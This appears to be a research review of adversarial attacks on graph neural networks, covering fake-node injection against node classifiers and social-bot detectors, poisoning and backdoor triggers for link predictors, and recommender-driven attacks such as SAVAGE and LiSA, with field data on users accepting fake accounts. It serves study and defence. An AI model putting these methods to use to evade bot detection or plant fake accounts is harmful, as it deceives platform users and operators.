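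In bot detection, annotators are looking for fake accounts. Experts labelled MGTAB, a social-bot detection data set, for example. If such annotators recognised a fake account and labelled it as a bot, the attacker would have given the detector another correct training example. The random-label results help the attacker only if the operator accepts wrong labels.

To use NIPA, the attacker must also be able to train a realistic simulated classifier, which requires the graph and at least some of the true labels. Sun and colleagues assume that enough real users will accept friend requests because they want social influence.

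### Fake users in locally private learning

*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses false labels, in a poisoning attack on GNNs trained under local differential privacy. To protect their privacy, users add random noise to their own features before sending them to the server. The server averages each user's noisy features with those of nearby users, which cancels some of the noise, and then trains a GNN. The attack adds fake users who carry random labels and report the most extreme values the noise rules allow. The attacker knows these rules but nothing about the model or the targets' features, labels or neighbours.

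Stronger privacy makes the attack more damaging because it requires more noise, which widens the range of permitted values. In one standard method, before rescaling for the number of features, a reported value may lie between about −4 and 4 under the weakest privacy setting tested and between −400 and 400 under the strongest. He et al. targeted 9% of the graph's nodes and connected each target to one fake user, sometimes using the same fake user for two targets. Under the strongest privacy setting, a GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 84.2% to 66.1% on Cora and from 89.1% to 81.2% on a Facebook graph. Accuracy across the whole graph fell less.

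Extreme values cannot be the whole explanation. In another of the methods they tested, an honest user's report for each selected feature is also one of the two extremes, and under strong privacy each extreme is almost equally likely. A fake user's report looks much the same, so the damage there must come largely from other parts of the attack, such as the random labels or all the fake users reporting on the same features.

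### Later attacks that learn by trial and error

G²A2C, which Ju and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an evasion attack on one target at a time. Its agent first generates a fake node's features and then chooses its edges. The agent queries the victim model after each new edge instead of training a surrogate classifier, and its reward is the increase in the target's loss, plus a bonus if the predicted label changes. Ju and colleagues argue that a surrogate misleads the attacker when its architecture differs from the victim's. Zhao and Zhang, in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, also criticize injection attacks for depending on knowledge of the victim's architecture. With one node and one edge, G²A2C raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 18.4% to 36.3% on Cora and from 8.5% to 98.7% on a sample of Reddit. The attack was generally much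 stronger on graphs with continuous features, where the agent can choose any value instead of only 0 or 1. These rates depend heavily on the set-up. For AFGSM on Citeseer with one node and one edge, Ju and colleagues measured 38.6%, while Tao and colleagues had measured 84.6%.

TIRBA, the evasion attack from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026), guides its agent to move the fake node's features towards the average features of the victim model's second most likely class for the target. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component. TIRBA made a GCN misclassify 63.8% of Cora targets, compared with 33.1% for G²A2C and 19.8% with no attack. Part of this advantage may come from looser limits on features. G²A2C rounds word features to 0 or 1, whereas TIRBA's formula produces fractions, and TIRBA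 can exceed its feature budget at a penalty. On PubMed, TIRBA raised the misclassification rate from 23.7% to 88.8%, but a random fake node raised it to 62.8%.

RoBCtrl (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is an evasion attack on models that detect social-media bots. *ROBCTRL* often calls the altered graph "poisoned", but the detector has already trained on clean data. The attacker controls 150 bots already in the graph and 50 new accounts. A diffusion model creates the new accounts by adding noise to real users' features and then removing it, which produces slightly altered copies. Three agents, one for each type of bot, learn which links to target accounts will fool a GCN surrogate.

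On the data set Cresci-15, RoBCtrl lowered a GCN detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 63.2%. About 63% of the labelled accounts in Cresci-15 are bots, so the detector did no better than one that classifies every account as a bot. On MGTAB, the GCN's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 76.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MGTAB's much denser graph, in which each new link has less effect. They also added links equal to 15% of the existing ones on Cresci-15 but only 0.35% on MGTAB. Accuracy also had less room to fall on MGTAB, where about 73% of the labelled accounts are human. The graph attention network started at 73.0% before any attack, no better than classifying every account as human.

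## Getting a fake account recommended and accepted: SAVAGE and field evidence

Most injection attacks treat every link to a real node as equally easy to get, although a Facebook friend request needs the other person's consent. On X, anyone can follow anyone, so the effect of a fake account depends on how the operator's GNN handles the direction of a follow. If the GNN ignores direction, as in most of these experiments, following the target is enough to influence its label. If it averages only over the accounts that a user follows, a fake follower has no effect on the target's label until the target follows back.

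Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, use a different attack budget. Their attacker can create as many fake nodes as there are real ones and link them to each other freely, but can connect them to only a limited number of real nodes. They argue that fake accounts are easy to create, while getting a real user to connect with one is hard. Their algorithm finds fake nodes rather than protecting a classifier, but the same budget would make sense for injection attacks.

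### How a link recommender scores pairs

A link predictor estimates how likely two unconnected nodes are to be linked. A site can use one as a link recommender by showing each user the highest-scoring strangers. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, introduced a simple example, the graph autoencoder:

Z = Â ReLU( Â X W₀ ) W₁

P = σ( Z Zᵀ )

The first line is a GCN without the final softmax. It gives each node an embedding, a list of 16 numbers, instead of class scores. The second line multiplies two nodes' embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights so that linked pairs score high and unlinked pairs score low.

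Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the target's is (1, 2). A stranger with embedding (1, 1) gets a sum of 3 and a probability of 0.95, while a stranger with (2, −1) gets a sum of 0 and a probability of 0.5. A fake account with (0.5, 1.5) gets a sum of 3.5 and a probability of 0.97, which puts it at the top of the target's suggestions.

Even a node with no links has an embedding, because a GCN uses each node's own features. These features improve link prediction. Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the citations in each graph and measured how often a hidden citation scored higher than a random unlinked pair. The rate was 91.0% on Cora, 89.5% on Citeseer and 96.4% on PubMed. Without node features, it fell to 84.3%, 78.7% and 82.2%.

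Even at a rate of 91%, a typical missing citation can rank too low to appear in a short list of suggestions. If 9% of the unlinked papers in Cora outscore it, about 240 papers rank above it.

### SAVAGE's objective

*Sparse Vicious Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Trappolini, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who wants an influencer to follow them. Its attack, SAVAGE, is an evasion attack on a link predictor whose weights the attacker knows. SAVAGE tries to get the attacker's account s recommended to a target t. It can change which accounts s follows and inject fake accounts that follow others.

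In their formulas, a node's embedding depends on the accounts it follows and on the accounts that those follow. The attacker can therefore change the embedding of s without anyone's consent. In the experiments, s and t start more than two steps apart, which is meant to keep t's own embedding unchanged. SAVAGE minimises

−log f(hₜ, h̃ₛ) + β · ‖Aₛ − Ãₛ‖₁ + γ · ‖v‖₁

Here f is the predicted probability that t will link to s, and hₜ and h̃ₛ are their embeddings after the attack. The first term shrinks as this probability rises. The second counts the edges that the attacker adds or removes, and the third counts the fake nodes in use. β and γ set the penalty for each edge and each node. Earlier attacks have a fixed budget and usually use all of it, whereas SAVAGE penalizes every edge change and fake node.

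Edges are either present or absent, so SAVAGE gives each possible edge change a value between −1 and 1 and optimises these values by gradient descent. It then adds edges with values of at least 0.5 and removes those with values of −0.5 or less.

The formula does not fully explain the published results. On Twitter, γ was 0.8 and SAVAGE used 58 fake nodes on average, which would add 46 to the loss. Raising the predicted probability from 0.04 to 0.73, roughly the difference between a weak random attack and SAVAGE, lowers the first term by only 2.9. An attacker minimising this formula would use far fewer nodes. Either the code scales the penalties differently or the search stops far from the minimum.

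### How often SAVAGE succeeds

Trappolini and colleagues tested seven graphs with between 2,500 and 10,700 nodes, after cutting down the larger ones. They report drawing 20 random pairs of attacker and target from each, although some of the published rates, such as 83%, are impossible with 20 pairs. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted probability of a link rose above 0.6. The table gives the success rate and the mean number of fake nodes on five of the graphs. AIGA is a greedy gradient attack they adapted from earlier work.

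| Graph | SAVAGE | Fake nodes | SAVAGE without penalties | Fake nodes | AIGA | Fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 75% | 58.0 | 95% | 95.3 | 60% | 100 |
| Google+ | 80% | 35.7 | 93% | 46.7 | 23% | 50 |
| Wikipedia votes | 100% | 14.2 | 100% | 29.7 | 40% | 50 |
| Citation2 | 85% | 13.1 | 85% | 37.7 | 90% | 50 |
| Cora | 83% | 47.6 | 83% | 59.8 | 80% | 80 |

The penalties cut the number of fake nodes by 20% to 65%. They didn't lower the success rate on three of these graphs, but reduced it by 20 points on Twitter and 13 on Google+. Even with the penalties, the attacker used dozens of fake accounts to reach one user on most graphs. The experiments don't show how many of these accounts were necessary, because Trappolini and colleagues report no test in which s changes only its own links.

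A probability above 0.6 does not guarantee that s will be suggested. The Twitter predictor was 94% accurate at this threshold. If it wrongly scored 6% of unlinked pairs above 0.6, about 440 strangers would pass the threshold for each user, and s would have to outrank nearly all of them to be suggested.

Trappolini and colleagues also checked whether the changes would fool simpler predictors the attack was not designed for. The number of neighbours that s and t shared rose 70-fold on average. The Adamic–Adar score, which gives less weight to shared neighbours with many connections, rose 61-fold. Resource allocation, which discounts such neighbours much more heavily, rose only 2.9-fold, so most of the new shared neighbours probably had very many connections.

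These ratios do not show whether s would have been recommended. The pairs began far apart, so a 70-fold rise could be from an average of 0.05 shared neighbours to 3.5, while many other strangers might share ten. Lin, Ji and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks*, also report that an evasion attack on a GNN link predictor transfers to such simple scores. In one of their examples, criminals want to hide a connection, which is the reverse of SAVAGE's example.

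### Poisoning the link predictor

Two other attacks change the graph before the link predictor trains. *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018, a different team from NIPA's) added or deleted edges between existing nodes to mislead DeepWalk and LINE, which learn embeddings from links alone. To make a link between nodes i and j look more likely, the attack tended to connect i to j's neighbours and j to i's. When it could not change either node's edges, it connected their neighbours to each other. A simple baseline that linked i and j to important nearby nodes raised the link's score about as much as the optimised direct attack.

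They also tried to worsen DeepWalk's predictions across a whole test set. On Cora, 300 edges added by the attack lowered its average precision from 0.917 to 0.503, about the level of random guessing, while 300 random edges had no effect. The graph autoencoder was more resistant to edges chosen to attack other methods.

*Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) trains a link predictor to respond to a trigger made of two fake nodes, connected in a particular pattern to the two nodes of a target pair. During training, the attacker adds triggers to some unlinked pairs and marks those pairs as linked. Later, attaching the same pattern to another pair makes the model predict a link there. Against a graph autoencoder on Cora, this worked for 81% of pairs, and the model's ranking accuracy on clean data fell by only about three percentage points.

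Randomly chosen features and links for the fake nodes already worked for 77% of pairs, so the optimisation added little in this case. The successful predictions were also weak, with an average probability of 0.61. The larger problem for an attacker on a social network is that the trigger needs links between fake accounts and real users, which are what the attacker is trying to get. The attacker also has to make the site's records show friendships that do not exist.

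### Whether people accept fake accounts

NIPA's designers assumed that enough users would accept friend requests from fake accounts. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011), in *The Socialbot Network*, had already measured how often Facebook users accepted such requests. They created 102 fake profiles with attractive photographs, connected them to each other and had them post random quotations. Over eight weeks, software sent 8,570 friend requests from these accounts, and users accepted 3,055.

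The first 5,053 requests went to randomly chosen users, who accepted 19.3% of them. Users accepted 22.3% of requests from profiles presented as women and 15.9% from those presented as men. The accounts then sent 3,517 requests to friends of the people who had accepted. Boshmaf and colleagues report a 54.6% acceptance rate for this phase, but their overall total implies 2,079 acceptances, or 59%, the figure that The Register (2011) reported. The rate reached 80% among users who shared many friends with the fake account.

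Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, all after users had reported them as spam. In a pilot study where the fake accounts were not linked to each other and did not post regularly, it had blocked 14 of 15. These results come from 2011, so a current platform may catch more fake accounts.

Mutual friends explain only part of the large difference between the two phases. The second group were friends of people who had just accepted a stranger, and may have been similarly trusting. They also probably had more friends than average, since people with many friends appear on more friend lists, and among the randomly chosen users, those with more friends accepted more often.

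In *The invisible handshake*, Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025) describe an experiment on X that isolates the effect of a mutual connection. Their bots followed thousands of users, and the experiment randomized whether a user saw that someone they followed also followed the bot. One visible mutual connection made users 35% more likely to follow the bot back. A 35% increase on Facebook's 19.3% would give only 26%, but the platforms differ, and many of the Facebook users shared more than one friend with the fake account. *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, the paper on the experiment, reports a larger effect when the user had interacted more with the mutual contact.

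Similarity between a fake account and its targets also helps it gain followers. In *Exploring the construction and infiltration strategies of social bots in sina microblog*, bots that followed people who posted about the bots' own topics gained more followers than bots that followed people at random. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (2025) found that Twitter users were more likely to follow back accounts that shared their politics. The researchers had bought 1,000 followers for each account to make it look authentic.

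In all these experiments, the fake account initiated contact. When an account is recommended, the target has to initiate contact, and none of the studies measured how often that happens. The nearest figure comes from Boshmaf and colleagues, whose bots received 331 friend requests from the more than one million friends of their new friends. They do not say how many of these requests came from Facebook's suggestions.

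### From an accepted link to a wrong label

None of these studies measured harm to a node classifier. Trappolini and colleagues leave this to future work, and the field experiments counted only connections. But the acceptance rates suggest how much weaker an injection attack might be when users must accept the link. At a 19.3% acceptance rate, an attack with one fake account would make the classifier mislabel at most a fifth of its targets, even if every accepted link caused an error. With ten fake accounts, the attacker could expect about two links to the target. Refusals matter less if the attacker wants to damage the whole graph, because the attacker can link to other users instead.

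People with many friends accepted more requests on Facebook, but high-degree nodes are harder to attack, so the users most likely to accept a fake account may also be the hardest to misclassify. People and link recommenders also tend to favour accounts like the target, while the injection attacks in earlier sections give fake nodes features typical of another class. A fake account that resembles the target too closely may gain the link without changing the label, so an attack such as LiSA has to mislead both the recommender and the classifier with the same features.

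## Deceiving a link recommender to harm a node classifier: LiSA

LiSA, an attack that Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka published in 2025, starts with a few fake accounts that have links to each other but none to real users. The site's link recommender suggests some of them to the target, the target accepts, and the node classifier then gives the target the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues call this a subgraph injection attack, where the subgraph is the fake nodes and the links among them. LiSA fits the strictest form of the budget that Bressan and colleagues use, which allows any links among fake accounts but none to real ones.

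The attack involves two altered versions of the graph. The first, G_p, contains the real graph and the isolated subgraph. The second, G_r, also contains the links that the target accepts from the recommender. LiSA is a poisoning attack by design, because the attacker plans for a recommender that trains on G_p and a classifier that trains on G_r. It is unclear from the description of the experiments whether the victim classifier was retrained on G_r or kept its weights from the clean graph.

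An isolated group of unlabelled accounts has no effect on a node classifier until a link connects it to the rest of the graph, but it can influence the recommender immediately, because the recommender learns from every link, including those between fake accounts. The effect on its weights is probably small, since five fake accounts can have at most ten links among them, while Cora has about 5,300. The attack depends mainly on where the recommender places the fake accounts' embeddings.

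### Resembling the target while changing its label

Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between the attacker's two goals, since resembling the target helps attract the link but makes the label harder to change. The severity of this conflict depends on how similar the recommender and classifier are. Suppose each account has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the target's are (1, 1). The recommender computes the embedding 2x₁ + x₂ and ranks strangers by the product of their embedding and the target's. The classifier averages the features of the target and its new neighbour, and labels the target correctly if x₁ + 2x₂ is positive for that average.

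The target's embedding is 3, so a stranger with the same features scores 9. A fake account with features (4, −4) has an embedding of 4 and scores 12, so it ranks above the stranger. Once the link forms, the average is (2.5, −1.5). The classifier's sum is then −0.5, and the label is wrong.

This works because the two models weight the features differently. If the classifier also used 2x₁ + x₂, any fake account with a positive embedding would push the target towards the correct label, and the recommender would never rank an account with a negative embedding highly. The example also shows that when a recommender multiplies embeddings, a large embedding pointing in roughly the right direction can outrank a perfect match.

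### Two surrogates and one loss

The attacker trains two surrogate models, a graph autoencoder for the recommender and a GCN for the classifier. The features F_s and edges A_s of the subgraph are then chosen to solve

minimise L_cls(G_r; θ*) + α · L_link(G_p; φ*)

where θ* = argmin L_train(f_θ(G_r)) and φ* = argmin L_train(f_φ(G_p))

This is a bi-level problem like Metattack's, but the inner problem involves training two models. The weight α sets how much the attacker cares about getting the link compared with changing the label.

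The link loss is the one that graph autoencoders normally train with, applied to the links the attacker wants:

L_link = −Σ log âᵢⱼ − Σ log(1 − âᵢₙ)

Here â is the predicted probability of a link. The first sum covers wanted links between real and fake nodes. A wanted link with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.97 adds only 0.03. The second sum covers randomly drawn pairs and penalises high probabilities for them, so the attacker can't minimise the loss simply by making every pair look likely.

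The attacker needs a wrong class to aim for in the classification loss. LiSA trains a classifier beforehand on a limited set of labels and uses the target's second most probable class as the attack label. If the classifier assigns the target probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, LiSA tries to raise the 0.2. The loss starts at −log 0.2, or 1.61, and falls to 0.11 when that probability reaches 0.9.

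The more common approach is to lower the original class's probability by minimising its logarithm, without choosing a replacement class. That logarithm is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, so the attacker can keep lowering the loss long after the label has changed. Zhang and colleagues avoided this approach because it makes the two goals hard to balance. With a fixed attack label, the classification loss can't fall below zero, and the link loss still affects the attack once the label has changed.

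If the classifier already misclassifies the target and its second choice is the correct class, the rule makes LiSA push the prediction toward the correct class. This is probably common on PubMed, because the dataset has only three classes and the GCN misclassified 21.6% of targets without an attack.

### Alternating between features and edges

LiSA starts with a random subgraph. In each round, it trains both surrogates for several steps and then changes either the features or the edges. It does not change both in the same round because changing an edge can alter the embeddings so much that the search fails to converge.

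LiSA updates the features by ordinary gradient descent on the combined loss. The published algorithm has no step that keeps features within the range found in real nodes or rounds them to 0 or 1, as Cora's word features require. It also has no step to differentiate through the surrogates' training, so LiSA probably treats the trained weights as constants. Doing so made Metattack much weaker, but it should matter less here because a fake neighbour can change the target's predicted label without changing any weights.

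For edges, LiSA combines the gradients of the two losses:

∇_str = ∇L_link + β · ∇L_cls

It adds missing edges to the subgraph where this value is lowest and removes the same number of existing ones where it is highest. β works in the opposite direction to α, since a larger β gives more weight to changing the label. On PubMed, Zhang and colleagues found that the attack did the most damage when both were near 1. Raising α usually produced more links, until the feature updates became too large for the search to converge.

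Five fake nodes have only ten possible links among them, and a fixed number of links can be placed in at most 252 ways, so an attacker could try every arrangement for a given set of features.

Most of the computation goes into handling the whole graph. On a 48-gigabyte graphics card, planning the attack on one target took 7 seconds on Cora, about 10 minutes on PubMed and 17 minutes on the largest graph, which has 22,470 nodes. Zhang and colleagues call this LiSA's main limitation, because the time grows with the square of the number of nodes. At that rate, a graph with a million nodes would take more than three weeks per target. *PEANUT* (2026), which presents an injection attack on models already in use, also argues that the computation needed for surrogate models and repeated optimisation limits attacks on large graphs. Its attack uses neither, but needs access to the node embeddings.

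### GraphCopy

Zhang and colleagues also designed a simpler attack, GraphCopy, as a baseline. It copies the target and everything within two steps of it, then adds random noise to the copied features to disturb the classifier. The copy of the target has almost the same surroundings as the target, so a two-layer recommender should give the two similar embeddings.

GraphCopy needs no optimisation, but the size of the copy grows roughly with the square of the target's degree. On the two densest graphs, attacking one target took a subgraph larger than 10% of the original graph, which is more than 765 fake nodes on the smaller of the two.

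Even with a near-copy of the target available, the recommender often suggested a different node. With a graph autoencoder as the recommender, GraphCopy got at least one link to 13.3% of targets on Cora and 61.8% on PubMed, while LiSA, using five fake nodes, got a link to 52.3% and 82.3%. On Amazon-Computers, a graph of products, GraphCopy linked to more targets than LiSA (45.3% compared with 34.0%), but LiSA caused more targets to be misclassified (35.5% compared with 29.1%).

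### Link success and attack success on five graphs

The experiments used Cora, PubMed, a graph of Facebook pages, and two Amazon graphs in which edges join products that customers buy together. On each graph, Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 random targets one at a time, with a new five-node subgraph for each. They assumed that the target would accept its three highest-scoring suggestions out of all the nodes in the graph. This is a stricter test of the recommender than SAVAGE's, which required only a predicted probability above 0.6. With random suggestions, one of the five fake nodes would be among the top three on Cora only about 0.6% of the time.

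The classifiers trained on labels for 5% of the nodes, and the attacker used those labels too. The table gives the results for a graph autoencoder as recommender and a GCN as classifier, the same two kinds of model that the attacker used as surrogates. The link success rate is the share of targets that gained at least one fake neighbour. The attack success rate is the share of targets misclassified after the attack, including those misclassified before it. The last column is an estimate of the error rate among targets that gained a fake neighbour, assuming that the other targets kept the error rate of the clean graph.

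| Graph | Neighbours per node | Error without attack | Link success | Attack success | Error among linked targets (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 18.7% | 52.3% | 48.6% | 76% |
| Amazon-Photo | 31.1 | 7.7% | 31.0% | 30.4% | 81% |
| Amazon-Computers | 35.8 | 14.7% | 34.0% | 35.5% | 76% |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 21.6% | 82.3% | 68.5% | 79% |
| Facebook pages | 15.2 | 11.7% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 84% |

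Attack success varies from 30% to 69% across graphs, but the classifier's estimated error rate on linked targets varies only from 76% to 84%. Most of the difference in attack success therefore comes from the recommender.

The estimate for Amazon-Photo is surprisingly high. A product there has 31 neighbours on average, so three fake ones should have limited influence. A GCN gives more weight to neighbours with few connections, but even if each fake node had only four connections, the three together would make up about a fifth of the first-layer average for a typical product. Perhaps the recommender mostly suggested fake nodes to products with few neighbours. The other likely reason is that the fake features were far more extreme than real ones, which the published algorithm does not prevent.

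Zhang and colleagues also tested LiSA on victim models that differed from the surrogates. One was a variational graph autoencoder, which represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single embedding. With this as the recommender and a GCN as the classifier, link success fell to 44.6% on Cora and 25.2% on Amazon-Photo, but attack success changed by less than two points on both. Another was GraphSAGE, a GNN that can handle nodes absent from training. With the original recommender, LiSA raised GraphSAGE's error rate from 21.4% to 55.1% on Cora and from 22.5% to 64.3% on PubMed.

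The third alternative, the linear classifier of Wu and colleagues, shows that an attack success rate can mislead when it includes errors the model made before the attack. LiSA's success rate on Amazon-Computers was 43.5% against this classifier and 35.5% against a GCN. But the linear classifier's error rate was already 44.0% without an attack, so LiSA did no net damage. Classifiers of this kind often match a GCN's accuracy, so this one was probably poorly trained.

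We can't simply subtract the errors the GCN made without an attack either, because LiSA may have corrected some of them. On Cora, LiSA changed the predicted label of 37% of the targets that the GCN had classified correctly if all the earlier errors remained, or 60% if LiSA corrected them all.

### How much the two goals conflict

Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of LiSA one at a time to find out what each contributes. The attack success rates again include targets that were misclassified without an attack (18.7% on Cora and 21.6% on PubMed).

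| Version | Cora, link success | Cora, attack success | PubMed, link success | PubMed, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LiSA | 52.3% | 48.6% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| No classification loss | 54.7% | 26.7% | 88.9% | 25.1% |
| No link loss | 0.0% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.4% |
| Random edges, optimised features | 39.6% | 35.0% | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Random features, optimised edges | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 19.6% |

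Fake nodes designed only to attract a link did little harm once they had it. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that a node made to resemble the target tends not to change the target's predicted label. But adding the second goal, misleading the classifier, reduced link success by only 2.4 points on Cora and 6.6 on PubMed. The two goals therefore conflict only fairly mildly in practice, as in the example where the two models weighted features differently. Cora has 1,433 features, which gives the attacker many ways to get a link recommended while misleading the classifier.

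The complete failure without the link loss may have a second cause besides lack of resemblance. An isolated subgraph has no path to the target, so unless a link has already formed, the classification loss provides no information about how to change the fake features. If the search used only links that the recommender proposed, this version had almost no information to guide its changes.

The subgraph's features matter most, since a subgraph with random features never got a link. Optimising the edges as well raised attack success by about 14 points on each graph.

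Zhang and colleagues also trained a graph autoencoder on the clean graph and used it to measure the cosine similarity between the fake nodes' embeddings and the target's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For an ordinary injection attack, the most common value was about −0.4, so its fake nodes would rarely appear among the target's suggestions. Most of GraphCopy's nodes had positive values, and LiSA's most common value was about 0.4 higher than GraphCopy's.

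Since cosine similarity can't exceed 1, GraphCopy's peak was at most about 0.6. That seems low for an attack made of copies, but most of its nodes are copies of the target's neighbours rather than the target. The noise may also be larger than "10%" suggests. If that means a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise vector across Cora's 1,433 features has a length of about 3.8, almost as long as the feature vector of a paper with 19 words, which has a length of 4.4.

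A further test on Amazon-Photo casts doubt on whether the attacker needs a subgraph. When the target accepted only one suggestion, the attack worked best with a single fake node, which has no links. Larger subgraphs helped only when the target accepted more suggestions. The best size was five nodes with five accepted links, and seven nodes with ten. If the target accepts more suggestions than there are fake nodes, the remaining links go to real nodes, which help the classifier recover the correct label.

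### The comparison with ordinary injection

Zhang and colleagues compared LiSA with an ordinary attack that gives each target one fake node, which links to the target with a fixed probability. The table shows the share of targets that a GCN misclassified, including those it misclassified before the attack.

| Graph | No attack | Ordinary, all links form | Ordinary, 50% form | Ordinary, 10% form | LiSA |
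|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.7% | 61.2% | 45.3% | 25.9% | 48.6% |
| Amazon-Photo | 7.7% | 39.8% | 27.1% | 11.4% | 30.4% |
| Amazon-Computers | 14.7% | 52.7% | 37.4% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| PubMed | 21.6% | 67.5% | 49.1% | 29.7% | 68.5% |
| Facebook pages | 11.7% | 71.4% | 43.9% | 17.7% | 48.0% |

They conclude that LiSA is about as effective as ordinary injection when half the links form, and much more effective when only a tenth do. The numbers support this, but the comparison treats the two attacks differently. Ordinary injection loses links because users refuse them, while LiSA's users accept every suggestion, so it loses links only when the recommender fails to suggest a fake account.

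If users accepted requests and suggestions equally often, ordinary injection would usually do more damage than LiSA. On Cora, it added 42.5 percentage points of error when every link formed, while LiSA added 29.9 when every suggestion was accepted. Assuming that refusals shrink both figures in proportion, users would have to accept suggestions 1.4 times as often as requests before LiSA did more damage. This ratio is also 1.4 on Amazon-Photo, but 1.6 on the Facebook graph and 1.8 on Amazon-Computers. On PubMed, the two attacks would do about the same damage at equal acceptance rates.

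The ordinary attacker also had only one fake node per target, while LiSA had five. With five accounts, an attacker could send each target five requests. In the experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook users accepted 19.3% of requests from strangers. At that rate, if each decision were independent, 66% of targets would accept at least one of the five requests, more than the 52.3% that LiSA reached on Cora with guaranteed acceptance. The expected error rate would be about 47%, even if fake neighbours after the first did no further harm. The decisions wouldn't be independent, though, because a user who refuses one stranger is more likely to refuse the next.

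At the same acceptance rate, LiSA's error rate on Cora would be at most about 33%. This assumes the best case for the attacker, in which either all or none of the three suggestions are fake, and one accepted link does as much harm as three.

The ordinary attack in the table may also be weaker than it should be. It doesn't have to deceive the recommender, so its fake nodes should do more harm per link than LiSA's. Yet when every link formed, it made the GCN misclassify 61.2% of Cora targets, while the estimate for LiSA's linked targets is 76%. The gap is far wider on Amazon-Photo, at 39.8% against 81%. This must be partly because LiSA can give the target up to three fake neighbours. Against GraphSAGE, the ordinary attack barely worked even with guaranteed links, raising the error rate on PubMed from 22.5% to 26.0%, compared with 64.3% for LiSA. A stronger baseline, with the same number of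 accounts and the same freedom over features, might change the ranking.

The results at 50% contain a smaller oddity. If half the Cora targets gain a link and the rest keep their original error rate, the overall rate should be midway between 61.2% and 18.7%, or 40.0%. The reported rate is 45.3%, and the rates for all the other graphs are also higher than expected. Perhaps the fake nodes for all 1,000 targets were in the graph together and harmed some targets they were not linked to, through shared neighbours or retraining.

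### What a real recommender would have to allow

No one in these experiments decided whether to accept a suggested link, and in four of the five graphs such a decision would hardly be possible. A published paper can't add a citation in response to a recommendation, and two Amazon products are linked when customers buy both. Only the Facebook graph resembles the social network in LiSA's scenario, and its nodes are pages rather than personal accounts.

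On a social network, LiSA's fake accounts would have no friends in common with the target, so the acceptance rate that Boshmaf and colleagues measured for complete strangers is a better guide than the 59% they measured among friends of earlier contacts. LiSA does have one practical advantage over sending friend requests, which is that users have less reason to report an account that the recommender suggests. In that study, Facebook blocked fake accounts only after users had reported them.

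Like the attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, *PEANUT* assumes that real users would accept links from the fake nodes, though it limits how many links those nodes have. LiSA is more realistic on this point, even though it assumes that users accept whatever the site suggests.

None of the models in LiSA's main results had defenses. Zhang and colleagues let the recommender choose from every node in the graph, but a site could restrict suggestions to friends of friends. It would then never suggest an account from an isolated subgraph, so the attacker would first have to persuade one of the target's friends to accept a fake account.

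## Why injected nodes are easy to filter, and attacks that imitate their neighbours

Restricting friend suggestions protects a classifier only from accounts that arrive through the recommender. A broader defence is for the classifier to ignore links between nodes with little in common. Chen and colleagues found that this stops ordinary injection attacks almost completely, then designed fake nodes that get past it. All of their attacks are evasion attacks on classifiers trained without the test nodes.

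### Replacing an added edge with a fake node

Chen and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best modification attack, while adding no more fake nodes than the modification attacker makes changes. The theorem assumes a linear GNN with fixed weights and a graph where every node has at least one neighbour.

Suppose the modification attacker adds an edge between the target u and a node v from another class. The injection attacker can instead add a fake node w, link it to both u and v, and give it features that have the same effect on u. In a one-layer model these features are

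X_w = X_v · √( 3 / (d_v + 1) )

d_v is v's degree before the attack and 3 is w's degree, with each node counting itself. If v has ten neighbours, the factor is √(3/12), or 0.5, so a fake node with half of v's feature values affects u as much as a direct edge to v would. The factor never exceeds 1, which keeps the features within the permitted range. The attacker can do more damage by using v's full values, which doubles the effect in this example, or by choosing features that v never had.

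With more layers, w also relays features between u and v, so its own features have to compensate. Chen and colleagues argue by induction that suitable features still exist. For deleted edges and altered features, they attach the fake node only to the target.

The comparison favours injection, because the theorem counts adding w as a single change although w brings two edges. The argument also works only for continuous features, which Chen and colleagues use. The theorem assumes fixed weights, so it does not cover attacks such as Metattack, which do most of their damage by changing what the model learns.

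### Why optimised features stand out

Attackers can give fake nodes any features, but this freedom also makes the nodes easier to spot. Chen and colleagues optimise the features by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that increase the classifier's loss and moves any value outside the permitted range back to its limit. They prove, under simplified conditions, that no step increases the cosine similarity between the fake node and the target.

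For example, suppose there are three classes and features encode only a node's class, so that the target has features (1, −0.5, −0.5) and a node from the second class has (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.5. A fake node that replaces an edge between them starts as a scaled copy of the second node, so it has the same similarity to the target. To increase the loss, PGD lowers the fake node's feature for the target's class and raises the other two. If values must stay between −0.5 and 1, the fake node ends at (−0.5, 1, 1), and its similarity to the target falls to −0.82.

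Theorem 2 uses class-only features like these. The defender finds the least similar pair of linked nodes in the clean graph and cuts every edge whose ends are no more similar than that pair. After this cut, an injection attack built by the replacement method does no more harm than the modification attack it came from.

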